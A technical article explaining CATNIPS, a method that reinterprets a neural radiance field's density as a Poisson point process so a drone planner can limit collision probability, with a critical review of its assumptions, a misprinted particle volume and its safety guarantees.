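# CATNIPS: collision probabilities for robots planning in neural radiance fields

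## Planning a robot's path through a scene learned from photographs

CATNIPS (Collision Avoidance Through Neural Implicit Probabilistic Scenes) is a method for planning the path of a robot, such as a small drone, through a three-dimensional scene that a computer has learned from ordinary photographs. The scene is represented by a neural radiance field, or NeRF, which is a function fitted to the photographs that gives a density and a colour at every point in space. A NeRF can produce convincing pictures from new viewpoints, but it does not list obstacles or record which points are solid, and a planner needs information of this kind to avoid collisions. CATNIPS computes the probability that a robot at a given position overlaps the scene, and the planner keeps that probability within a limit that the user sets.

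The work comes from Stanford University's Multi-Robot Systems Lab, which Mac Schwager directs. Stanford lists Timothy Chen, the first author, as a doctoral student in aeronautics and astronautics. Preston Culbertson earned a doctorate in the same lab, had moved to the California Institute of Technology when the work appeared, and is now an assistant professor of computer science at Cornell. The first version, Chen, Culbertson and Schwager's *CATNIPS* (2023), went online in February 2023. The journal version, *CATNIPS* (2024), appeared in *IEEE Transactions on Robotics* in April 2024. It defines collision differently and adds flights of a real drone. NASA's University Leadership Initiative and the Toyota Research Institute funded the research, and a NASA fellowship supported Culbertson.

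### What a NeRF stores and how it learns

*NeRF* (Mildenhall, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2020) introduced the representation as a way to make new pictures of a scene from existing ones. Its neural network takes a position p and a viewing direction d, and returns a density ρ(p) and a colour c(p, d). The density depends only on position, so the geometry is the same from every viewpoint. The colour can also change with direction, which lets the network reproduce highlights on shiny surfaces. The network's weights store the whole scene and take up about 5 megabytes in the original design.

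Density here is a rate. If a ray of light has got as far as some point, then ρ times a very short further distance dt is the probability that the ray stops within that distance. Tagliasacchi and Mildenhall (2022), in *Volume Rendering Digest (for NeRF)*, derive the rest from this definition in a few lines. Let T(t) be the transmittance, the probability that the ray travels a distance t without stopping. To go slightly further, the ray must first reach t and then survive the next small step:

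T(t + dt) = T(t) · (1 − ρ dt)

So T shrinks at the rate ρT, and the solution is an exponential: T(t) = exp(−∫ρ), with the integral running along the ray up to t. If the density is 2 per metre everywhere, about 14 percent of rays (e⁻²) get through a metre of the stuff. The probability density for stopping exactly at t is the chance of getting there times the rate of stopping there, T(t)ρ. A pixel's colour is then the average of the colours along its ray, weighted by where the ray is likely to stop:

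C(o, d) = ∫ T(t) ρ(r(t)) c(r(t), d) dt, from t = t_n to t = t_f

In this integral, o is the camera's position, d is the direction of the ray through the pixel, and r(t) = o + t·d is the point at distance t along the ray. The limits t_n and t_f are the nearest and farthest distances considered, and C is the expected colour. A computer can only approximate the integral, so Mildenhall and colleagues cut each ray into 64 bins, sampled one random point in each, and then added 128 samples in the stretches that had contributed most to the colour.

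To train the network, the software computes C for a pixel in one of the photographs, using that photograph's camera position, and squares the difference between C and the pixel's colour in the photograph. Because the integral is differentiable, gradient descent can adjust the network's weights to reduce this squared error, called the photometric loss, over many pixels and photographs. Training requires each camera's pose, meaning its position and the direction it pointed. For real photographs, Mildenhall and colleagues estimated the poses with COLMAP, a program that recovers them from the overlap between images. They used 100 images for each realistic synthetic scene and between 20 and 62 phone pictures for each real scene.

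The original network took one to two days to train on a single graphics processor. Chen and colleagues note that by the time of CATNIPS, newer implementations needed seconds, so a robot could plausibly build its own map as it moved. *GaussGym* (2025) still describes slow training as a core limitation of NeRFs and points to 3D Gaussian splatting as the remedy. Splatting represents a scene as oriented Gaussian blobs, which a graphics processor can draw very quickly. The survey *Neural Radiance Fields for the Real World* (Xiao, Chierchia and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless treats the NeRF as the framework from which such alternatives grew.

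### Why density does not say what is solid

The photometric loss compares only colours, so any density that reproduces the photographs achieves a low loss, even if it puts matter in empty space.

Volume rendering was developed for smoke, fog, wax and living tissue, as Miller, Chen and colleagues (2023) point out in *Objects as volumes*. In those materials, density reflects how thickly particles fill the space. NeRFs apply the same equations to solid objects such as tables and walls. Miller and colleagues worked out what density would have to mean for an opaque object whose exact shape is uncertain. They start from the occupancy of a point, which is the probability that the point lies inside the object, and show that density depends on both that probability and how steeply it changes from place to place. So even in a theory built for solid objects, the density at a point differs from the probability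 that the point is solid.

A NeRF that captured a surface perfectly would have zero density outside it and infinite density inside. Chen and colleagues argue that a trained NeRF reaches neither value, because the fitted function is continuous and the photographs leave some doubt about where the surface lies. This is slightly too strong for zero, since the original network clips negative outputs and can return exactly zero. But training pushes density to zero only where stray density would make a rendered image differ from a photograph, so a corner that few cameras saw can keep a low density. No finite density marks the boundary between empty space and a solid object.

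The usual workaround is to choose a density cutoff anyway, treat everything above it as solid, and either extract the boundary as a mesh (a surface made of triangles) or fill in an occupancy grid (a block of small cells marked full or empty). *Differentiable Surface Rendering via Non-Differentiable Sampling* (2021) uses a common cutoff of 50, taken from Mildenhall and colleagues, and gets an accurate but noisy surface from a NeRF that renders high-quality images. *BakedSDF* (2023) describes a more troubling case with the same cutoff, in which a flat table top came out uneven because the network had reproduced a vase's reflection by placing a mirror-image vase beneath the surface. The rendered images were fine, but the error in the geometry would matter to a robot about to land on the table.

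No single density cutoff can be right, because the light a layer stops depends on its thickness as well as its density. Mildenhall and colleagues scaled their synthetic scenes to fit a cube 2 units wide. At that scale, a layer of density 50 stops only 39 percent of rays if it is 0.01 units thick, but more than 99 percent if it is 0.1 units thick. A cutoff of 50 treats the two alike. Worse, it leaves out of the mesh a layer of density 40 that is 0.2 units thick, even though that layer stops practically all light.

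*RePose-NeRF* (2025) still attributes the coarseness of meshes extracted from NeRFs to sensitivity to the threshold, and *Construction of Digital Terrain Maps from Multi-view Satellite Imagery* (2025) calls the threshold arbitrary. Both discuss training a signed distance function instead, which gives the distance to the nearest surface, negative inside an object and positive outside. The surface is where the function equals zero, so its location is no longer ambiguous. However, methods of this type tend to over-smooth the geometry and lose thin structures, according to *Delicate Textured Mesh Recovery from NeRF via Adaptive Surface Refinement* (2023). This matters for a drone, which needs to avoid railings and cables.

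Chen and colleagues add an objection that concerns safety more than looks. A density field contains information about how certain the reconstruction is in each part of the scene. A cutoff reduces that information to yes or no, so no planner can then calculate the risk of a path from it.

### NeRF-Nav: density as a penalty

Chen, Culbertson and Schwager had already planned paths on the raw density once, with four co-authors. Adamkiewicz, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Vision-Only Robot Navigation in a Neural Radiance World*, described a system, now known as NeRF-Nav, for a robot that carries a single colour camera and has a finished NeRF of its surroundings. The system represents the robot's body by a finite set of points, typically a grid filling its bounding box. For one time step it uses the inequality

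P(collision) ≤ Σ ρ(b) s(b), summed over the body points b

where s(b) is the distance that point b travels during the step. Each term is roughly the chance that a ray of light covering the same short distance would stop. The sum comes from Boole's inequality, by which the probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate probabilities.

The planner adds this sum, as a penalty, to a measure of control effort and searches for the path with the lowest total. It starts with a rough route, either a straight line or the output of A*, a shortest-path search on a grid. Gradient descent then shifts the waypoints towards regions of low density. For a quadrotor, the search can work on positions and headings alone, since these and their rates of change determine the motor commands, a property called differential flatness. After each action the robot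 takes a new picture, estimates its position by comparing the picture with what the NeRF predicts, and plans again. In a simulated playground, the penalty rose and fell with the robot's actual overlap with the scene, so it was at least a usable guide.

The sum is much weaker as a probability. The inequality depends on the assumption that whatever stops light also stops a moving body, which Adamkiewicz and colleagues state openly. The sum also grows with the number of points used to represent the body, so doubling the points in the same drone roughly doubles the sum. It can exceed 1, which makes it useless as a bound on a probability. For a drone hovering motionless inside a wall, the sum would be zero, because s(b) is zero at every point.

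NeRF-Nav's planner treats the collision figure as a penalty, so it can accept a riskier path if that path saves enough effort elsewhere. In the CATNIPS paper, Chen and colleagues write that NeRF-Nav neither quantifies the probability of collision nor directly constrains it. This is a little harsh on their own earlier work, which does give an upper bound, but it is fair about the outcome. A user could increase the weight on the penalty but could not request a path with at most a 5 percent chance of collision. *FOCI* (2026), which plans paths through Gaussian-splat scenes, makes the same distinction. It describes NeRF-Nav as using the NeRF's opacity directly as a collision measure, and CATNIPS as the step that made it possible to compute a collision probability.

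Chen and colleagues discuss one other approach to safety in NeRFs, which rendered depth maps from the NeRF and checked each step against them. They regard it as complementary to NeRF-Nav. Such a filter can reject an unsafe next step, but it does not plan far enough ahead to choose a route.

### Chance constraints

Adamkiewicz and colleagues mentioned a chance constraint as an alternative they had not used, and expected it to need more sophisticated optimisation. A chance constraint requires some condition to hold with at least a stated probability. Suppose a commuter faces unpredictable traffic and wants to stay in bed as long as possible while still catching the train on at least 95 mornings out of 100. The commuter picks the latest departure time that meets this requirement. If missing the train instead carried a penalty to be weighed against extra sleep, a commuter who valued sleep enough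 might miss it one day in five.

For a robot, the condition is avoiding collisions. The planner looks for the path that minimizes its objective among those that meet this condition with at least the required probability. CATNIPS calls this probability the safety threshold, σ, and typical values are 0.95 and 0.99.

Roboticists had used chance constraints for years before NeRFs existed. According to Chen and colleagues, most of that work treats the robot's own position as uncertain and the map as known. Planners that also allow for errors in the map usually assume that the errors are Gaussian or that the robot's motion obeys linear equations, because a computer can then handle the probabilities quickly. One such method gives each obstacle a Gaussian position and treats the collision probability as constant across the robot's body, which is reasonable only for a small robot. Others describe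 obstacles as solids with flat faces and attach a probability to each face. The planner then has to choose which side of each obstacle to pass, and the number of combinations can make the problem slow to solve.

A NeRF represents a scene as a density at every point. It fits none of these schemes because it has no faces and no separate obstacles whose positions could have a Gaussian error. CATNIPS treats the density, up to a constant factor, as the intensity of a Poisson point process, a random scatter of points in space. It uses the expected number of points inside the robot's body to compute the probability that the robot and scene overlap by more than a permitted volume. The software evaluates this probability over a grid of small cubes, or voxels, marks every cube that it cannot certify as safe, and fits a smooth path through the rest.

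## Turning the NeRF's density into a random cloud of points

The density in a NeRF describes what happens to a ray of light, which has no width. A robot's body fills a volume, so a planner needs the probability that a region of space contains matter. To calculate this probability from the density, Chen and colleagues find a random three-dimensional scene that would produce the same pictures as the NeRF. The scene can be a Poisson point process, which is a random cloud of points, and textbook formulas then give the probability that any shape contains a given number of those points.

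### The Poisson point process

Suppose raindrops fall independently on a pavement, with an average of two per slab. Many slabs will have one or two drops, a few will have five, and about 14 percent will be dry. The number of drops on a slab follows a Poisson distribution, which depends only on the average.

A Poisson point process extends this idea to space. Its intensity λ(x) is the expected number of points per unit volume near x, and it can vary from place to place. Adding up the intensity over a region B gives the expected number of points in that region, Λ(B) = ∫ λ(x) dx. The number of points actually in the region, N(B), has a Poisson distribution with this mean:

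Pr(N(B) = m) = Λ(B)^m · exp(−Λ(B)) / m!

The definition also requires the counts in non-overlapping regions to be independent, so knowing the count in one region does not help predict the count in another.

Setting m = 0 gives the void probability, the chance that the region contains no points at all:

Pr(N(B) = 0) = exp(−Λ(B))

The probability that a region contains no points shrinks as the region grows or the intensity rises. For the paving slabs it is e⁻², or about 0.14. Each point can also carry a label, which in CATNIPS is a colour.

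### From a pixel to the rendering integral

One pixel of a photograph takes in a narrow pyramid of space that widens away from the camera, called the pixel's frustum. Cut the frustum crosswise into thin slices of thickness Δt. A slice with cross-section A has volume A·Δt, so it contains λA·Δt points on average and is empty with probability exp(−λA·Δt). The slices do not overlap, so their counts are independent and the probability that all of them are empty is the product of the separate probabilities. Multiplying exponentials adds their exponents, and as the slices become thinner the sum becomes an integral:

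Pr(no points up to depth t) = exp(−∫ λA ds), from s = t_n to s = t

Suppose the pixel takes the colour of the first point along its line of sight. The probability that this point lies no deeper than t is 1 minus the expression above. Differentiating with respect to t gives the probability density of the first point's depth:

f(t) = λA · exp(−∫ λA ds)

Integrating the colour at each depth, weighted by f(t), gives the pixel's expected colour. This is the NeRF's rendering integral with λA in place of ρ, so a cloud of coloured points with λA = ρ gives every pixel the same expected colour as the NeRF. At a density of 100 per metre, a 2 cm stretch contains two points on average and stops a ray with probability 1 − e⁻², or about 0.86.

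The first version of the paper treats the frustum as a straight beam with the width w and height h of the pixel on the image plane. The cross-sectional area is then wh at every depth, and λ = ρ/(wh). But the area a pixel covers grows with distance, so a fixed area cannot be right at every depth.

The published version brings in the size of the particles. Let A_ref be the cross-section of a particle, and let γ, the occlusion fraction, be the share of the pixel's cross-section that must be covered before the pixel counts as blocked. If one particle is just large enough to block the pixel, the pixel's cross-section there is A_ref/γ. Putting this in place of A gives the paper's Corollary 1:

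ρ = A_ref λ / γ

The particle size and γ can't be determined from photographs. Twice as many particles of half the cross-section would produce the same pictures. With γ = 1, a density of 100 per metre could mean 100 particles of 1 square millimetre in every cubic centimetre, or 10,000 particles a hundredth of that size. Chen and colleagues accept that they cannot know what the scene "defines as an occlusion event", and set γ = 1, which means full coverage. This is the most cautious choice, because γ cannot exceed 1 and a higher γ gives a higher intensity for a given density and particle size. The collision calculation measures overlap by counting what they call auxiliary particles, and for these they choose a cross-section about the size of a pixel close to the camera.

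### What the derivation assumes about the scene

A NeRF samples density along a thin line, while the Poisson calculation uses everything inside the frustum. The two agree only if the scene varies little across a pixel. The paper's first version requires density and colour to be constant over that distance. The published version requires only the average density over a pixel-sized ball to equal the density at its centre, but colour must still be constant throughout the ball.

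In the paper's example, a scene 2 m long, the ball has a radius of about 1.4 mm. This is half the diagonal of the 2 mm square that each pixel covers when 1,000 pixels span the scene. The assumption does little harm at this scale, because the photographs contain no finer detail and a drone is far larger than the ball. It is less reliable for a thin cable, where density and colour can both change within the ball. The radius also grows with the scene, and would be about 14 mm for a 20 m hall photographed with the same number of pixels.

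CATNIPS also assumes that no two training rays cross. A NeRF's colour depends on the viewing direction, whereas each point in the process has one fixed colour. If no rays cross, the training photographs show each point from only one direction, so one colour is enough. This is a reasonable assumption for lines of zero width, since two random lines in three-dimensional space almost never meet. But pixels have width, and their frustums overlap constantly. They have to overlap because a NeRF learns depth by comparing views of the same place from different cameras.

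In the first version, Chen and colleagues conjecture that averaging over a pixel causes aliasing, the visible errors that NeRFs make when cameras view a scene at different scales. They cite the success of Mip-NeRF, a later design that renders the volume behind a pixel instead of a line through it, as a reason to think that learning λ directly could improve the geometry.

### Matching the pictures without matching the room

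In the published paper, Chen and colleagues write that their result settles a debate over whether NeRF density has a probabilistic meaning. The result shows that such a reading is mathematically possible, but not that the real room behaves like the resulting cloud. The first abstract calls the point process an "interpretation" of the NeRF, and the published one calls it a "transformation", which is a welcome change given this limit.

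Chen and colleagues describe training as moment matching, which chooses a model's parameters so that its averages agree with the data. A purple pixel in a photograph could come from a purple wall, or from a blue wall behind a red layer that stops half the light. Both give zero photometric loss. In the second case, the Poisson process puts a red obstacle in the pixel's line of sight with probability one half, at a place where the real room may be empty. Photographs from other angles usually rule out the red layer. When they don't, the probability of one half comes from how the two colours mix, and there is no reason to expect it to match how often such obstacles really exist.

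Even a perfect match on every pixel would not determine which random scene to use. A pixel's expected colour depends on where matter lies along one ray, while a collision depends on how matter is arranged across many rays. Two random scenes with the same stopping probabilities along each ray would produce the same expected images, even if parts appeared independently in one scene and all together in the other.

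As a visual check, Chen and colleagues drew a random cloud of points from the process for a simulated model of Stonehenge and laid it over the true surface. The points lined up with the surface, which is good evidence that the density was concentrated around the stones, but the comparison doesn't test whether a stated collision risk of 5 percent is accurate.

The first version also contains the makings of a sharper test. If a laser scanner measures distances d_i along a set of rays, the process assigns those measurements a log-likelihood:

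log P = Σ [log ρ(r(d_i)) − ∫ ρ(r(t)) dt], with each integral running from t_n to d_i

Chen and colleagues propose using the formula to estimate the robot's position. It could also be used to compare the NeRF's predicted depths with measured ones, although adding up the rays this way treats them as independent.

### Solid objects and independent points

Independence is the process's least realistic property for a furnished room, because if one part of a table is present, the part next to it almost certainly is too.

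Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a shelf exists, and the robot's body would overlap ten equal sections of it. The shelf is either wholly there or wholly absent, so the robot has a 10 percent chance of touching it. Under a Poisson process that gives each section an independent 10 percent chance of being there, the probability of touching at least one is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65 percent. A planner using that figure would be too cautious.

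The error can also go the other way, making the collision probability too low. The published version permits a small overlap before it counts a collision, so its result depends on the probability of a larger overlap. The chance that at least half the sections are present is 10 percent for the real shelf, but only about 0.2 percent for ten independent sections. Assuming independence keeps the total overlap close to its average, which underestimates the chance that the whole shelf is there.

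Miller and colleagues show that the exponential law for light does not require independent particles. In smoke or fog, the law corresponds to particles scattered by a Poisson process. For solid objects, they start instead from a random function that equals 1 inside the object and 0 outside. The vacancy v(x) is the probability that the point x lies outside. They prove that the exponential law holds along a ray exactly when the function has the Markov property there, meaning that the chance of the next point being inside the object depends on the last known point and not on the ones before it. If light must also behave the same way in both directions along the ray, the density for a ray travelling in direction ω is

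ρ(x, ω) = |ω · ∇ log v(x)|

This is how fast the logarithm of the vacancy changes along the ray.

Under the formula, a very different room can stop the same share of light. Suppose the front of a wall probably lies somewhere within a 2 cm stretch, so the vacancy falls exponentially from 1 to 0.14 across it. The logarithm of the vacancy falls by 2 over 0.02 m, so the density is 100 per metre and 86 percent of rays stop, as before. Behind the stretch, the vacancy stays at 0.14, the chance that there is no wall at all. Its gradient is zero there, so the density is zero too, although any given point is solid with probability 0.86. A Poisson process with zero intensity would have no points there. This mismatch arises because density is the rate at which light stops given that it has come this far without hitting anything, while a robot's body may overlap the region whether or not light could reach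 it.

Density in this theory can also depend on direction, since a ray that skims a surface is less likely to stop than one that meets it head on. A NeRF uses a single density for all directions, and so does CATNIPS. Results on DTU, a standard benchmark of scanned objects, support the theory. Miller and colleagues report a mean surface error of 1.57, against 1.84 and 2.17 for two earlier methods. But they doubt that the exponential law suits solids at all, and say they kept it because most earlier work had found it a convenient approximation.

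Holalkere, Bindel and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic Poisson Surface Reconstruction with One Solve using Geometric Gaussian Processes*, keep the correlations between parts of an object. The "Poisson" in their title refers to an equation, not to point processes. They start from scanned points with known surface directions and draw many complete surfaces that fit the scan. To find a collision probability, they place points on the other object and use the sampled surfaces to compute a joint probability over all those points. An earlier version of the technique discarded the correlations in its input to save time, and they show that this gives poor results for queries that depend on how parts of the surface vary together. They concede that the full calculation may be too slow for real-time use. The Poisson process needs only one integral over the robot's body, which is a large part of its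 appeal for a planner.

In *Geometry-Grounded Gaussian Splatting*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) extend the work on solids to scenes made of Gaussian blobs by giving each blob its own vacancy. They still treat a ray's encounters with different blobs as independent. They also state that photographs alone are not enough to recover high-quality shapes from splats, and they add depth constraints during training.

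### Uncertainty about which NeRF is right

The Poisson process models the randomness within one trained NeRF. It doesn't account for uncertainty from training, which could have produced a different NeRF from the same photographs. Statisticians call this uncertainty epistemic because it comes from missing knowledge.

*Bayes' Rays* (Goli, Reading and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a flat line segment viewed by two simple cameras with four pixels in all. Many curved lines would produce the same four pixels, and training may settle on any of them. The same problem appeared in three dimensions with a NeRF of a laptop, trained on 40 views from the front and back. The laptop looked almost perfect from the training cameras but badly distorted from another angle.

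Their method measures how far each part of a trained NeRF can move before its rendered images get worse. It lays a grid over the scene, with a small displacement at each grid point, and calculates how sensitive the rendered colours are to each displacement. The geometry is uncertain where the colours hardly change. The calculation takes about 90 seconds and needs no retraining. On eight scenes, the resulting uncertainty tracked depth errors almost as well as the spread among ten separately trained NeRFs, which takes much more computation to obtain. The method does not account for noise or inconsistencies between photographs, and it treats the displacements as uncorrelated. It also does not give a collision probability, because moving the existing geometry cannot measure the chance that an obstacle is missing from the NeRF.

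In the published paper, Chen and colleagues say that *Bayes' Rays* deals with the distribution over NeRF parameters, while their own work identifies the distribution that a given NeRF represents. They hope that later work will combine the two. Yet they also write that they aim to quantify risk accurately "regardless of the quality of the trained NeRF". The same robot position could have a high collision probability in a poor NeRF and a low one in a good NeRF, so they regard the probability as a measure of the NeRF's quality near that position.

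That holds when poor training produces haze. Too few photographs can smear a surface over several centimetres or leave stray patches of density, called floaters, in open air. Both raise the expected number of points and keep the robot away from those areas.

Poor training can also leave a region with almost no density. *Density-aware NeRF Ensembles* (2022) examined rays through regions that no training camera had covered. Separately trained NeRFs all rendered these rays black, because each assigned almost no chance of stopping anywhere along the ray. Their colours barely varied, so colour variation alone misses the uncertainty there. The method therefore adds an uncertainty term that grows when a ray passes through the scene without stopping.

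CATNIPS has no such term. If the density in an unseen corner is close to zero, the expected number of points is too, and the corner looks safe. The first version proposes the entropy of the process, ∫ λ(1 − log λ) dx, as a guide to which parts of a NeRF the photographs cover well. But the entropy also goes to zero as λ does, so the unseen corner would appear almost certain. Similarly, no light reaches the interior of a solid object, so the photographs cannot show whether it is full or hollow. If the NeRF models it as hollow, the overlap with a robot looks smaller than it is.

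One remedy is to train several NeRFs and compare their densities. *Density Uncertainty Quantification with NeRF-Ensembles* (2023) does this at each point on a 3D grid, which suits collision checking better than comparing colours. But if every network gives a density near zero in a region, the spread is also near zero, even if no camera saw the region, so a planner would need separate information about which regions the cameras had seen.

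Training choices can also change how certain a NeRF appears. Some NeRFs are trained with an extra penalty that squeezes density into thin layers. Goli and colleagues warn that the spread of a ray's possible stopping points can then fail to measure uncertainty. By the same reasoning, such a penalty would make the collision probabilities in CATNIPS sharper even with no new photographs.

More recent work has largely moved to Gaussian splatting. *PRIMU* (2025) reports that splats, too, often don't match the scene's real geometry even when the images look right. It builds uncertainty maps from the errors and camera coverage it associates with each splat. *QuantileGS* (2026) uses observed errors to set calibrated bounds, so that a chosen share of new errors should fall within them. These bounds apply to the colours of rendered pixels, but a robot needs bounds on the positions of surfaces.

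## The collision probability and what is guaranteed

Let B be the region of space that the robot's body fills at a given position and orientation. The Poisson process puts a random number of points inside B, and a safety rule uses that number to decide whether there is a collision. The first version of CATNIPS counts even a single point as a collision. The published version lets the robot overlap a small volume of scene matter before counting a collision. This makes the rule more usable in a hazy NeRF, but it adds several settings, one of which has an inconsistent value in the paper.

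### From a single point to a permitted volume

In the first version, the collision probability is the chance that B contains at least one point, which is 1 minus the void probability:

Pr(N(B) > 0) = 1 − exp(−∫ ρ(x)/(wh) dx), with the integral running over B

Here w and h are the width and height of a pixel. The robot's pose is probabilistically safe if this probability is at most σ, so a user who accepts a 5 percent risk sets σ to 0.05.

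The rule is very strict. With pixels 0.1 mm wide, a 5 percent limit allows an average of only 0.051 points in the drone's whole body. If the drone fills one litre, the density inside it can average at most about 5 × 10⁻⁷ per metre. At that density, light would travel nearly 2,000 km on average before stopping. A haze that thin makes no visible difference to a picture of a room, so training barely penalizes it. The result also depends on the camera, because halving the width and height of a pixel quadruples the expected number of points at the same density.

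In the published version, the user chooses the interpenetration volume V_max, the amount of scene matter allowed inside the robot. CATNIPS counts this matter in auxiliary particles of volume V_aux, so the robot may contain at most N_max = V_max/V_aux of them.

The calculation needs Λ, the average number of auxiliary particles in B. Nobody knows the size of the particles in the original process, so Chen and colleagues keep the total volume of matter the same and divide it into auxiliary particles instead. If an original particle has volume V_ref, it becomes V_ref/V_aux auxiliary ones. Both kinds have the same length δt, so V_ref = A_ref δt and V_aux = A_aux δt, where A_aux is the auxiliary particle's cross-section. Substituting λ = γρ/A_ref, the relation between intensity and density, makes the unknown A_ref cancel:

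Λ = (V_ref/V_aux) ∫ λ dx = (γ/A_aux) ∫ ρ dx

The number of auxiliary particles follows a Poisson distribution with mean Λ, so the chance of staying within the allowance is

Pr(N ≤ N_max) = exp(−Λ) · Σ Λⁱ/i!, summed over whole numbers i from 0 to N_max

Under Definition 2 in the published paper, a pose is probabilistically safe if this probability is at least σ. If V_max is smaller than one particle, only the term for i = 0 remains, and the rule becomes exp(−Λ) ≥ σ. This is the first version's rule, except that σ is now the minimum allowed chance of safety instead of the maximum allowed chance of collision. A 5 percent risk is therefore σ = 0.95 in the published version, where it was σ = 0.05 in the first. The change can easily mislead a reader of both papers, especially since the published text still calls the quantity a collision probability.

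The first version also has a formula for the probability that two NeRF objects collide. It takes the region where both densities are above zero, finds the probability that each object has a point there, and multiplies the two probabilities. But the two points could be far apart within that region. If both densities are slightly positive everywhere, the region is the whole scene, and the formula gives a collision probability close to 1 however far apart the objects are. The published version leaves this formula out.

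### A worked example and a misprinted volume

Suppose V_max is 10⁻⁶ m³, or 1 cubic centimetre. The paper uses this value in its tests, but in units scaled to the scene, where it is between 0.8 and 3 percent of the robot's volume. The paper gives V_aux as 2 × 10⁻⁸ m³, so the robot may contain at most 50 particles. To be 95 percent sure of staying within that limit, the average number of particles, Λ, must be at most about 39.9. For 99 percent, it must be at most 35.9. These two limits on Λ come from solving the paper's formula and are not stated in the paper.

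The printed V_aux is 100 times the volume given by the paper's own dimensions. Chen and colleagues take the cross-section from one pixel of a camera with a 50 mm focal length, a 90-degree field of view and 1,000 pixels across. Its image plane is 100 mm wide, so each pixel is 0.1 mm wide and A_aux is 10⁻⁸ m². For the length, they use the spacing between samples along a ray, which typically has 100 to 200 samples, and choose a spacing δt of 20 mm for a scene 2 m long. The resulting volume is 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ m³. With this smaller particle, the same V_max allows 5,000 particles.

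The table compares the three rules, assuming γ = 1 and a 0.1 mm pixel for all three. The last column gives the average distance that light would travel in the densest uniform haze each rule allows for a one-litre drone at a 5 percent risk.

| Rule | Particles allowed | Largest Λ at 5% risk | Largest Λ at 1% risk | Average distance light travels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 0 | 0.051 | 0.010 | 1,950 km |
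| Published version, V_aux = 2 × 10⁻⁸ m³ | 50 | 39.9 | 35.9 | 2.5 km |
| Published version, V_aux = 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ m³ | 5,000 | 4,885 | 4,838 | 20 m |

The inconsistency changes the permitted density by a factor of about 120. The printed volume would be right for a pixel 1 mm wide, which has a cross-section of 10⁻⁶ m². If Λ also used that cross-section, the 50-particle rule would allow an integrated density ∫ρ dx of about 4.0 × 10⁻⁵ m², close to the 4.9 × 10⁻⁵ m² that the 5,000-particle rule allows. Combining the printed volume with the printed cross-section allows only 4.0 × 10⁻⁷ m², which would make the planner too cautious. It is unclear from the paper which combination produced its results, so anyone using the released code should check both values there.

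### Why V_max matters more than σ

Chen and colleagues say the probability is "relatively insensitive" to A_aux, because N_max and Λ both change by the same factor. This is roughly true of the amount of density the rule allows. In the example above, a hundredfold change in A_aux, with V_aux changed to match, changed that amount by less than a fifth.

The probability at a particular position can change much more. Suppose the average particle count, Λ, is 90 percent of the limit, N_max. With a limit of 50 and an average of 45, the chance of staying within the limit is about 80 percent, so the position fails at σ = 95 percent. With a limit of 5,000 and an average of 4,500, the chance is practically 100 percent, so the position passes. The results differ because a Poisson count typically varies by about the square root of its mean, which is 15 percent of the mean at 45 but only 1.5 percent at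 4,500.

With small particles, then, the overlap hardly varies, and the chance constraint becomes nearly a fixed limit on integrated density:

∫ ρ dx ≤ V_max/(γ δt)

The safety threshold σ has almost no effect on the permitted density. In the 5,000-particle case, raising σ from 95 to 99 percent lowers the permitted density by 1 percent, while cutting V_max to a tenth lowers it by slightly more than a factor of ten. Near the limit, a 5 percent rise in density lowers the probability that a position is safe from 95 to 5 percent. A density fitted to photographs is unlikely to be that accurate, so the difference between those two probabilities probably means little.

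According to CATNIPS, computing collisions does not require the size of the original particles. This is right for the average overlap, but the collision probability also depends on how much the overlap varies, which the particle size determines. In CATNIPS this variation comes from a particle size that the user picks, not from the photographs.

Because the probability changes so abruptly, its gradient would also be of little help to other planners. Chen and colleagues point out that the probability is differentiable, so a planner that uses gradients could work with it directly, but with 5,000 particles it is very close to 0 or 1 at most positions.

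Unlike A_aux, the length δt does not cancel. With the usual 100 to 200 samples per ray, δt could reasonably be anywhere from 10 to 20 mm for a 2 m scene. Chen and colleagues chose 20 mm, the strictest value in that range. Using 10 mm would allow about twice as much density.

The fixed limit also means that V_max caps the overlap weighted by density, not the actual volume by which the robot may push into a solid object. With δt at 20 mm and γ at 1, scene matter with a density of 50 per metre counts at its actual volume. At a density of 500, each cubic centimetre counts as ten, so the robot may overlap only about a tenth of a cubic centimetre. For a perfect NeRF, with infinite density inside every object, no overlap would be allowed, however large V_max was. This is reassuring for surfaces that the NeRF has learned well, but less so for a thin cable to which it gives a density of 5, because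 each cubic centimetre then counts as only a tenth of one.

### Safe at each point, not along the whole path

Under Definition 4, a trajectory is probabilistically safe if every point on it is. This is a stronger requirement than checking a few waypoints, because it also covers the points between them. But it does not limit the chance of a collision somewhere along the trajectory. Chen and colleagues make this distinction in Remark 3 of the published paper and say they claim no safety rate for full trajectories.

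A path of ten positions, each exactly 95 percent safe, meets Definition 4. If the positions are far enough apart that the robot's body never occupies the same space twice, the ten outcomes are independent under the Poisson process, so the probability that all ten are safe is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. At 99 percent each, it would be about 0.90.

Ten positions exactly at the limit is a bad case, since a drone usually spends much of its flight in open air. Overlapping positions also share some points, so if one is safe, its neighbour is more likely to be safe too, and the chance that all ten are safe rises above 0.60. The model leaves out a further connection between positions near the same object. If the NeRF has put a wall in the wrong place, every position along that wall may be unsafe.

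The first version could easily have given a figure for the whole path, because it counts a collision whenever any point lies inside the robot. The probability of a collision-free path is then the void probability of all the space the robot sweeps through. For the ten positions, the average numbers of points add up to 0.51, and exp(−0.51) is again 0.60. The published rule has no such shortcut, because a robot can pass through more than V_max of matter over a long flight without ever containing that much at one moment. A planner could protect the whole path by requiring the entire swept space to contain no more than V_max with probability σ, but it would become very cautious on a long path.

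The abstract is worded less carefully than Remark 3 and describes trajectories "guaranteed to satisfy a user-specific collision probability". Chen and colleagues go further on their project page, where they call the method "a guaranteed safe robot planning pipeline". A user who sets σ to 95 percent could reasonably take either phrase to mean that 95 percent of flights will be collision-free, which the method does not guarantee.

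### A random scene and an exact robot

In the published rule, only the scene's geometry is random. The rule takes the robot's position and orientation as exact, whereas chance-constrained planning usually treats them as random and the geometry as known.

The 5 percent probability therefore describes uncertainty about the room's shape, given the NeRF, rather than how often repeated flights in one room would end in a collision. The room has only one actual shape, so a robot that follows a path exactly and gets through once will get through every time. A comparison with real collisions therefore has to cover many positions or many scenes.

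Chen and colleagues argue that planning from perception must acknowledge some chance of collision, because the cameras or the reconstruction could always be wrong about which space is occupied. Only a perfect NeRF would remove this uncertainty and make collision avoidance purely geometric. This is a good reason to state a risk instead of promising none, but the stated risk must be roughly accurate to be useful.

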